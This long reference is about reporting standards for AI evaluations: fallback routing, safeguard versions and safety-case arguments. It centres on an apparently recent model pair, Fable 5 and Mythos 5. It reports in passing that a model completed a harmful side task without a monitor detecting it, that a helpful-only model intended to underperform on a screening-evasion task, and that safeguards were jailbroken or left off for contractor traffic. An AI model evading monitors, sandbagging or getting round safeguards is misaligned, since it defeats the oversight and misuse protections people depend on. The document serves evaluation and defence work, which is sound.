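Item 13 and Item 24, which is new in the 2025 version, distinguish the planned treatment from the one delivered. An AI evaluator likewise needs to distinguish the system requested from the system that answered.

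The case for item 10 rests on how often researchers changed their plans without telling readers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the companion guide, cites two comparisons of trial protocols with the published reports. In one, 62% of 102 reports had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. In the other, the main outcomes differed from those in the protocol for 40% of 48 trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

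The flow diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed, randomized, treated as planned, followed to the end and analyzed, along with the losses at each stage and the reasons for them. Suppose a report gives a recovery rate of 75%, and the diagram shows that the researchers assigned 100 patients to the drug but analyzed only 80. A reader can work out that 60 of those 80 recovered, so the rate for all 100 lies between 60% and 80%. If the other 20 stopped taking the drug because of side effects, the reader also has reason to suspect that the true rate is near the bottom of that range.

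According to the companion guide, authors should distinguish patients who were lost from patients whom the researchers chose to exclude. "Protocol deviation" is not a sufficient reason for an exclusion, and authors should define who is in each analysis instead of relying on labels such as "per protocol". An AI report should likewise define a label such as "unaided tasks", because a reader can't tell from the label how many tasks the evaluator left out. In one review, trial reports with a flow diagram described what happened to participants much more thoroughly than those without one. The diagrams may not explain all of that difference, since careful authors may be more likely to include them.

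### Whether checklists improve reporting

Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete trial reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 CONSORT items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove endorsement caused the difference.

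Experiments have been less encouraging. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomized trials with medical journals. Peer reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email listing ten important and often neglected items to check. Among 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the email and 66.6% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 points, so the email may have helped a little but not much. Among 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

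Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to help authors while they were still writing, as they describe in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates improves completeness of reporting*. They gave half of 130 authors a writing template with the checklist items built in, and recommended a checklist to the rest. Only 37 authors sent back a manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of the items and the others 50%, but there were too few manuscripts to distinguish a useful gain from no effect.

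Struthers and colleagues also describe two earlier tools based on CONSORT. Students who used COBWEB while writing in a supervised session produced better reports. WebCONSORT had no measurable benefit when authors at 46 journals received it after submitting their manuscripts. The studies differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a checklist works better when people use it early.

Using a reporting checklist early matters even more in AI testing than in medicine. A medical author who forgot to describe the randomization can usually look it up when a reviewer asks. If an evaluator's harness never logged fallbacks, there is no record to check, and the provider may have changed the system by then. Evaluators should therefore use the checklist to decide what the harness saves.

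### Algorithm versions in CONSORT-AI

CONSORT-AI, an extension for medical trials of AI, appeared in September 2020 with 14 additional items. One requires authors to state which version of the algorithm they used. Others cover how they handled poor-quality input, what errors the system made, and whether outsiders can access it.

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 later trials against the full CONSORT-AI list. The median trial met 90% of the items, but only 20% of trials met the item on algorithm version. A report can therefore meet most of the items without identifying which version of the software the trial used. Only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and 3 of the 52 journals recommended or required it, so the 20% figure may be low partly because some authors had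 never seen the item.

A single version number is enough to identify a program that stays the same throughout a trial, such as software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that CONSORT-AI assumes such a static product, whereas general-purpose AI systems change through updates, new prompts and further training. For these systems, authors would have to report which version each participant used and when, along with any other model used in its place.

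### What published AI evaluations leave out

In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academic papers omit such details. They started with 112,303 records that mentioned language models and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law or coding. They could read the full text of 4,766 of these. They first posted *Frontier Lag* in May and revised it in September, and the table gives omission rates from the revised version.

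| Detail | Papers checked | Share that omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | 4,757 | 81.6% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 524 | 78.8% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | Not broken out | 94.4% |
| Prompting strategy | Not broken out | 28.1% |
| At least one of the settings that applied | 3,052 | 98.8% |

Reporting was worse in abstracts. Of the 1,044 about a model with a reasoning option, 97.8% did not state whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

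These percentages are approximate. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the data, and half of the papers they could read in full were medical. But the omission rates are so high that correcting moderate errors would still leave them high.

The missing dates also made the audit's main finding less certain. The audit found that researchers usually test models well behind the best available, as measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median gap of 10.45 points. The gap would be 14.84 points if those tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they took place a year earlier. Stating the test date in each paper would have removed this uncertainty.

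Reuel and colleagues found similar omissions outside academic papers. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, company reports and other sources. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had disclosed 16.6% of those settings and the developers had disclosed none.

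Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. If the reports omit the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model, the harness or a fallback.

### Three proposals for AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should name the exact model version, describe the safety measures active during the test, give the number of runs, report results under alternative conditions, and state which results would have disproved their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues warn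 that testing only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. STREAM comes closest to what a safety assessor needs, though its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

The Evaluation Cards system, which Reuel and colleagues presented in June 2026, builds each card from existing databases and flags what is missing, because people have seldom kept up with forms they must fill in by hand. It also traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset and measure behind it. To combine results, it matches labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only the dated label identifies a snapshot, and the model behind the other two can change, so a card should keep the original label next to the standardized one.

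Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test off-the-shelf models. Its items include the exact model identifier, the access method, the dates, the reasoning effort and the tools. They suggest that journals reject a paper outright if it lacks the model version, a claim that fits the kind of model tested, or the reasoning mode. Under a separate specification, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing version or date, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled. The minimum disclosure for a commercial service should include the date, because readers can compare it with the provider's announcements to find out which classifier was probably running.

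The next table compares the items in each list with four facts that a reader of a mixed run needs.

| | Served model | Fallback rate | Safeguard version | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | Treatment as delivered | Nearest equivalent: patients who did not get the assigned treatment | No equivalent | Important changes, with reasons |
| CONSORT-AI | Algorithm version | No added item | No added item | As in CONSORT |
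| STREAM | Exact version tested | Not in the summary checklist | Active safety measures, but no mention of their version | Changes to how testers drew out the model's abilities, but no general item |
| Evaluation Cards | Standardized name and run settings | Not among the settings used to judge reproducibility | Not among those settings | Differences between runs; changes made during a run go in linked records |
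| VERSIO-AI | Exact identifier, access method and dates | No item | No item | No item |

These lists from the three AI proposals have no separate item for the fallback rate. An evaluator could name Fable 5 as the model, fill in every VERSIO-AI item and publish the 93.18% score on GPQA Diamond without revealing that Opus 4.8 answered about two in five questions.

### A disclosure checklist

The checklist below is this reference's own synthesis of these proposals and the methods in the earlier sections, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves reporting. The middle column lists the minimum a leaderboard should disclose, given that readers mostly use leaderboards to choose models to look at more closely. The right-hand column lists what to add when someone will rely on the result for a decision that is high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model that may be dangerous.

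| Item | Leaderboard minimum | Add for a high-stakes claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | One sentence on what the score measures | The full estimand, dated before the run, with a rule for each kind of interruption |
| 2. Requested and served systems | The name requested, the main settings and every model that answered | Versions, system prompt, tools, harness, and the share of requests each model answered |
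| 3. Surface and dates | The app, program or API used, the host, and the first and last day | Account type, service tier and request times |
| 4. Safeguards | On, off or partly on | Which classifiers ran, and a version label or the date of the last known change |
| 5. Fallback counts | Tasks attempted, handed over and left unanswered | Counts by cause and subject, per attempt and per task |
| 6. Scoring rule | Whether fallback answers and refusals earn credit | Rules for retries, partial credit, crashes and missing data |
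| 7. Alternative scores | The score with fallbacks counted as failures | The unaided-task score, and the safeguards-off score if the provider allows that test |
| 8. Deviations | Any that could change the ranking | All important ones in the main text, with scores with and without the affected tasks |
| 9. What the tester could not observe | One line | Each gap, its cause and its possible effect on the claim |

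The "surface" in item 3 is the product or interface through which the tester reached the model. It is a separate item because the same flagged question can get an answer from Opus in Claude Code and a refusal through the API.

Item 5 should always include the number of attempts, as in "40 of 500 tasks", because a percentage alone doesn't show what was counted. If the tester also gives the number of passes in each group, readers can calculate the other scores.

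The leaderboard minimum fits in a short note. An invented entry might read:

> We tested Fable 5 through the Claude API from 1 to 3 September 2026, using high effort, no tools, default safeguards and fallback to Opus 4.8. The results measure the service with fallback. It passed 355 of 500 tasks (71%), counting fallback answers. The service handed 60 tasks to Opus 4.8, which passed 30, and none went unanswered. If fallbacks are counted as failures, the pass rate is 65%. We know of no deviations, but we did not check for unreported changes.

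A reader can check the second score by subtracting 30 from 355, which gives 325, or 65% of 500. They can also calculate that Fable 5 passed 325 of the 440 tasks it finished alone, or about 74%.

### The checklist applied to Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's result for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a good test case because the company disclosed more than most. Besides the score of 84.3%, it reported the share of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8, and the scores of Mythos 5 and of Opus 4.8 alone. The next table uses those figures to fill in the checklist and lists the items they don't cover.

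| Item | Filled in | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Share of trials passed by Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 | The decision that the score should inform |
| 2. Requested and served systems | Requested Fable 5; Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered | How many requests each model answered |
| 3. Surface and dates | Presumably before the launch on 9 June 2026 | The interface and the exact dates |
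| 4. Safeguards | On | The classifier version, and whether customers got the same one at launch |
| 5. Fallback counts | 93 of 445 trials (20.9%) | How the 93 were spread over the 89 tasks |
| 6. Scoring rule | Fallback answers earned credit | Treatment of any crashed or repeated trials |
| 7. Alternative scores | Safeguards off: 88.0%, from Mythos 5 | The refusal-as-failure and unaided-task scores |
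| 8. Deviations | Nothing | Whether any occurred |
| 9. What the tester could not observe | Nothing | Any statement of gaps |

The missing classifier version mattered within a month. The relaunch on 1 July introduced a new cybersecurity classifier, so customers who read the 84.3% figure after that saw a result for safeguards Anthropic no longer used.

A flow diagram for the same result runs from the tasks attempted to the trials scored. The count of 375 passes comes from applying the 84.3% score to 445 trials. The ranges in brackets show all a reader can work out about the blanks.

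```
89 tasks, 5 attempts each
  |
445 trials
  |
  +-- 352 finished by Fable 5 alone
  |      passed: BLANK (282 to 352)
  |      failed: BLANK (0 to 70)
  |
  +-- 93 handed over to Opus 4.8
  |      passed: BLANK (23 to 93)
  |      failed: BLANK (0 to 70)
  |
445 trials scored: 375 passed, 70 failed
```

Anthropic could fill in all four blanks by reporting one number, the count of the 93 handed-over trials that passed. If 70 passed, for example, then Fable 5 passed 305 of the 352 trials it finished alone. Its unaided score would be about 87%, and its score with refusals counted as failures would be about 69%.

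Vals AI's figures for Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark fill in all four places. But the reported total of 267 "tasks" is exactly three times 89, so Vals AI was probably counting three attempts at each task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 267 attempts are weaker evidence than 267 different tasks. Reporting the number of tasks and the number of attempts separately, as item 5 requires for a high-stakes claim, would show which was counted.

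### Objections to fuller disclosure

Evaluators already have many forms to fill in, and every extra field takes time. Reuel and colleagues cite this burden as a reason earlier documentation schemes were not widely used. But some items take much less work than others. A harness that saves each response can produce the fallback counts and most of the scores automatically, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three core items would add about two sentences to a paper. Repeated runs and a safeguards-off test take the most work, so they belong only in the right-hand column. A small team that cannot do them can still publish its result, as long as it limits the claim.

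Extra numbers can also make a result harder to read. A leaderboard with four scores for each model would confuse many visitors, and some would pick whichever score favored their preferred model. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing one main score in advance and placing the scoring rule and the fallback count beside it. Everything else can go on a linked page. Hopewell and colleagues likewise let authors put details in supplementary files and don't impose a fixed layout. The fallback count should stay next to the score because people copy scores into slides and news articles without following links.

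The security objection is stronger, because attackers study which requests a classifier stops, and a task-by-task list of refusals would save them work. A table of fallback rates by subject could also point them to a dangerous subject that the classifier seldom catches. An overall count is much less useful to them, since anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones fall back. The report can identify the classifier's version by an arbitrary label, because readers mainly need to know whether it changed between two tests. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. The public then has to trust the third party, but that is better than no outside check.

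Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold how they route requests or what their system prompts contain. Most of the checklist concerns results, such as how many tasks another model answered, which an outside evaluator can publish without knowing the routing rules. The system prompt is harder to leave out, because it can affect every answer. A company that won't publish it could give it a version label and report when it changes. Item 9 can record which facts are withheld and why, as in Schmalbach's proposed route receipt, so that a buyer can decide whether the omissions are acceptable.

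Evaluators may also complete a checklist without telling readers much. The medical evidence supports this worry, since trials that met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items mostly failed to name the software version, and reminders to reviewers barely helped. Yes-or-no items are the easiest to satisfy with empty statements. An evaluator can truthfully tick "fallbacks reported" after writing only that some occurred. Counts are harder to fake because they have to add up. If leaderboards required four whole numbers (tasks attempted, tasks handed over, and passes in each group), software could reject an entry whose parts did not match its total. That check would have caught the mismatch in the Agents' Last Exam figures. It would not catch invented numbers that add up, so high-stakes claims also need raw records that an auditor can inspect.

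Even buyers who don't care which model writes the answers need more than the as-served score, unless their tasks closely match the benchmark and they can expect the service to stay the same. Few buyers are in that position. Suppose two services both score 80%. The first never falls back, while the second hands 40% of the benchmark tasks to a fallback model and passes 65% of those and 90% of the rest. If a buyer's own work triggers a fallback 70% of the time, and the pass rates carry over, the first service will still pass 80% of the tasks but the second only about 73%. The buyer could not predict this from the scores alone. With the fallback counts, the buyer could run a small sample of their own tasks, measure how often those trigger a fallback, and estimate the difference before signing a contract.

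## Using the results in a safety case

A developer can't safely find out by trial whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so the decision to release it has to rest on an argument from test results. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted them.

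A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't break into a company's network, and offer as evidence that it failed all 50 attempts on a simulated one. The argument has to explain why those failures are evidence about real attacks. The developer would need to show that the model was really trying, and that the simulated network was no harder to attack than a real one. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, so engineers often draw a safety case as a tree.

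AI developers are still learning to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Even a sound evaluation can support the wrong claim if the tester ran a different configuration from the one the claim describes.

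*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases into several types, including claims about a model's capabilities and claims that hold only under stated constraints. Routing and fallbacks especially affect three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What to test | Result that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't do the harmful task | The weights with classifiers off, refusals trained away, and good tools and prompts | A low score with fallback on |
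| Safeguard: users can't get the model to do it | The deployed classifiers and fallback, under attack | A count of blocked requests that leaves out the fallback model's answers |
| Continuity: the service still matches the one tested | The current configuration, compared with the tested one through change records | An unchanged model name |

### Inability claims

If a model lacks a dangerous skill, nobody can misuse that skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making this argument about hacking. The evidence usually comes from proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the reasoning that a model that does badly on the proxy tasks probably lacks the ability to cause the real harm. This reasoning fails if the model did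 badly for another reason, such as a fallback.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how large the error could be. Anthropic asked models to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an older version of the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If a tester ran Fable 5 with fallback on and every trial fell back to Opus 4.8 at the start, the score would be about 9%. If the classifiers blocked every trial, it would be zero. Both scores would be accurate for the service, but they would underestimate what the weights can do by about 80 and 88 points.

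Even with the classifiers off, a test can understate what a model can do, because the model itself may refuse or the prompt may be poor. Developers therefore often train a "helpful-only" version that is meant to answer every request, and look for prompts that bring out its best performance. In one test, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. The rate was near zero with the standard prompt and 9.2% after an automated search found a better one.

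Inability claims also become harder to support as models improve. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company no longer uses them to show that a model is below its risk threshold. Anthropic now bases its conclusion that Mythos 5 can't automate AI research mostly on the experience of its own staff, who found the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. METR, an independent evaluator, tested a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't automate projects lasting several weeks, but it could not establish an upper limit from the tasks alone.

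### Safeguard claims

When a model is known to be dangerous without safeguards, the developer has to argue that the safeguards make misuse too difficult. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer. A red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each success takes and estimates how many real attackers would be willing to spend that long.

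The calculation has a simple form:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The developer calculates the risk once as if the AI did not exist and once for the AI with its safeguards. The difference is the risk the AI adds. In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. An unrestricted AI would raise that to 0.4% for anyone who works with it for 60 days. The safeguards add 40 days, and only five of the 20 people would keep going for the full 100.

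| | Expected successes per year | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.020 | – |
| Unrestricted AI | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.035 | 0.015 |

The safeguards remove three quarters of the added risk in this example, even though a determined attacker can still get past them. Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model is still useful because it shows that the developer needs to measure how long it takes to get harmful help from the deployed service.

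Fallbacks complicate that measurement. A request that Fable 5 doesn't answer may still get a harmful answer from Opus 4.8, so the red team has to record whether help came from Fable 5, the fallback model or neither. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model), and the same scale works for fallback answers. Suppose the classifiers stop 90 of 100 harmful requests, and Fable 5 answers the other 10 in full. A tester who runs the service in blocking mode would record 10 points of help. In the default service, Opus 4.8 might answer 40 of the 90 with an average grade of 0.3, which adds 12 points and brings the total to 22.

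### Continuity claims

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes two claims about continuity. One is that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning the tested safeguards are no harder to break. The other is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the service runs.

The hypothetical developer keeps a red team working after launch and promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any harmful request. A month would be soon enough in that case, but far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

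This kind of promise was tested within days of Fable 5's launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers could prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government applied export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass did not give access to the skills that distinguish Fable 5.

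Because of the new classifier, the June red-teaming no longer described the service exactly. Whether its results carry over depends on whether Anthropic added the new classifier to the existing ones or replaced one of them, which it did not say in the announcement. If Anthropic added it, an attacker would have to get past all of them, so the service should be at least as hard to break as before. If it replaced one, the new classifier could have gaps that the old one did not. Newer tests provide better evidence than this reasoning. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions and found them extraordinarily strong. The research group FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions and published the results in late July, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks,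 but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

A safety case also has to name the models it covers. METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the report did not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview. A safety case that cites the Fable 5 card should also give the date of the version it used, because Anthropic corrected the card's summary on 25 June. The summary had described the risk from the model's own misaligned behavior as "low", while the main text had "very low".

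### The configurations behind the Fable 5 system card

Readers can sort the system card's main conclusions into the same kinds of claim, although Anthropic did not write it as a safety case. Anthropic chose whether to test Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "depending on context" and aimed to label each result. This is reasonable because no single configuration could support every conclusion. The biological conclusions use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

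| Conclusion | Version tested | Main assumption left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic should treat the model as CB-1 | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | None that matters much, because Anthropic assumed the worse answer |
| The model falls short of CB-2 | The earlier helpful-only version and the final Mythos 5 | The two versions are about equally capable |
| Its hacking ability is in the lower of two risk tiers | Mythos 5 with safeguards off; early versions at UK AISI | More computing or better tools would not lift it into the higher tier |
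| Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 separately, and Fable 5's classifiers | Opus 4.8 gains nothing from work done before a fallback |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely hard to break | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Both versions resist attack about equally well |

Testing an earlier version only slightly weakens the CB-1 conclusion. Anthropic treated the model as dangerous and applied the matching safeguards, so a test that underestimated its abilities would not have changed the decision.

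The CB-2 conclusion is more vulnerable because it is an inability claim about a model near the threshold. Anthropic called it "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. Expert red-teaming used the earlier helpful-only version, as did the trials that measured how much the model helped people. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

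The assumption matters because the two versions supplied different parts of the evidence. Some of the strongest signs that the model might reach CB-2 came from the final version. In one exercise, pairs of a biologist and an AI expert designed a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. (According to Anthropic's description of methods, this exercise used the final model, although a later passage suggests that people in such tests "generally" used the earlier one.) The main signs that the model falls short, weak original ideas and poor judgment, came largely from the red-teaming and trials with the earlier version. If the final model has better ideas and judgment, the case that it can't reach CB-2 is weaker than it looks.

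Helpful-only training had not removed all reluctance either. Anthropic used another model to check 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged most strongly. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it intended not to try too hard to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic thinks this probably didn't affect its conclusions much, partly because experts would have noticed such reluctance during red-teaming. That seems reasonable, though the transcripts it checked came from automated tests and did not include the red-teaming sessions.

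Anthropic could check much of this with little effort. The automated CB-2 tests rarely trigger refusals, and the final model already has scores on them. Running the earlier version on the same tests would show whether the two versions are similar in skills such as designing RNA sequences. Comparing their original ideas and judgment would still require experts to repeat a few red-teaming tasks with both versions, without knowing which was which.

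Testing hacking ability with the safeguards off was the right choice because it shows what the weights can do. The evidence that Fable 5 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 is less direct. Anthropic did not report cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 in the card, saying that its classifiers consistently trigger and hand the work to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building an exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 could therefore take over after many turns of work by Fable 5, a much stronger model. Fable 5 made no progress in the separate blocking-mode tests, which suggests that the early turns achieve little on their own, but they could still include a good plan that Opus 4.8 would not have thought of.

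Running ExploitBench on Fable 5 with fallback on would test Anthropic's claim directly. If Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 alone, the result would support the claim. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it describes Fable 5's general behavior as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. That description works when each request goes to one model or the other, but a long task that switches between models may turn out differently than it would with either model alone. The card also includes some behavioral tests of Fable 5 with its safeguards on, which are better evidence of its general behavior.

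The safeguard tests used two models. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Most of those hours appear to come from the Opus 4.8 version, though a reader could easily assume that all of them were on Fable 5.

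That version is a sensible stand-in because it uses the same classifier. But the safeguards start with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and Anthropic had to train a separate probe for each model. It is unclear which probe is easier to fool, so the stand-in may not be conservative in the sense that Clymer and colleagues require.

UK AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards, and its findings are more mixed. Within hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably for a whole one. These results still fit Anthropic's stated expectation that the safeguards would hold for several days against top experts, but they would have disproved a claim that the safeguards can't be broken.

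### An argument tree and a broken branch

The tree below arranges this evidence into a safety case about the use of Fable 5 for hacking. The top claim sets a limit on acceptable risk, as Clymer and colleagues do.

```
C0  Public access to Fable 5 keeps the risk of serious
    cyberattacks below limit T
 |
 +-- C1  Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is too weak to
 |       push the risk above T                  [inability]
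 |         Evidence: capability tests of Opus 4.8
 |
 +-- C2  Users can't get the stronger model's hacking
 |       skills                                 [safeguard]
 |    |
 |    +-- C2.1  Every route to the model runs the classifiers
 |    |           Evidence: a list of routes, each one tested
 |    |
 |    +-- C2.2  The classifiers hold against skilled attackers
 |    |           Evidence: red-teaming of the launch version
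 |    |
 |    +-- C2.3  Work done before a fallback gives Opus 4.8
 |                no dangerous head start
 |                Evidence: MISSING (needs a test with fallback on)
 |
 +-- C3  The service still matches the one tested [continuity]
           Evidence: change records and repeat tests
```

C2.1 is easy to take for granted, but a claim like it would have been false for the classifiers Anthropic uses as biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in one of the company's risk reports. Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.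 Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

This happened before Fable 5 existed, but the same mistake would break the tree above. Even if red-teaming of the public service were excellent and C2.2 were true, an attacker with a contractor account could avoid the classifiers, and more red-teaming there would not help. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety engineers as usually concentrating on harm from the intended use of a system. A misuse case, however, has to assume an attacker who looks for the least protected route.

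To repair the branch, the developer would need different evidence:

- a list of every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and cloud hosts, with a harmless test request that should trigger the classifiers on each one
- a daily comparison of the number of exchanges with the number of classifier decisions, which in this case would have shown a gap of about 400,000 a day
- a search of the stored exchanges with the classifiers, to find out whether anyone received dangerous help while they were off

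The first two would support C2.1 from now on. The third would show how much harm the gap might have done, if the developer still had the records. Until it has this evidence, the developer can limit C0 to the routes it has checked.

C1 can fail even if Fable 5 doesn't change. At launch, Anthropic described the fallback in its apps as the most recent Opus model, and by August it was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Tests of Opus 4.8 don't measure its successor's abilities, so a safety case for biology would have needed new evidence for its version of C1 as soon as the fallback changed.

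### Assessing the model or the whole system

Safety engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. Long points out that if the boundary is too small, the case leaves out some of the risks, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for risks it can't control. For AI, the main dispute is whether the boundary should contain only the weights or the whole service.

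Weight theft is the best reason to assess the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the classifiers and train away the refusals. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a determined and well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities this way. Trusted-access programs are another reason, because they give some users a version with certain safeguards off. Evidence about the weights also stays valid longer, since a provider can change a classifier or a system prompt at any time without changing the weights.

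Most people can reach only the service, which can behave very differently from the weights alone. Anthropic tested how Fable 5 handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately in 58% of them through the API without a system prompt, and in 96% with a near-final version of the Claude app's system prompt. The difference is large even with margins of error of 14 and 6 points. Someone who assessed only the weights would have judged the app much too harshly. A developer who cited the 96% for a counseling app built on the API would be making a more dangerous mistake, because that app would not include Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic calls the Fable 5 results in that part of the card "a point-in-time snapshot".

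Tools and permissions matter for the same reason. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on safety claims, uses the example of a charity's AI agent that can read donor records and send emails. Instructing the agent to keep the records confidential makes a leak less likely but not impossible. If the charity removed the agent's access to the records, the agent could no longer leak them, even though its weights would be the same.

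In June 2026, the US government applied both kinds of boundary to the two Claude models. Its first order restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), while Fable 5 stayed unavailable for a few more days. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so releasing it first makes sense only if the assessment includes the people who will use it.

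Neither boundary is enough for a developer that offers the same weights in several forms. Each group of people with access needs its own branch of the safety case.

| Who has access | What they can reach | What the case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the Claude app | Fable 5 with classifiers, fallback and Anthropic's system prompt | The safeguards work in the app |
| A user of another company's app | Fable 5 with classifiers and that company's own prompt, tools and fallback settings | The safeguards work in that app too |
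| A vetted network defender | Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted | Vetting and monitoring prevent misuse |
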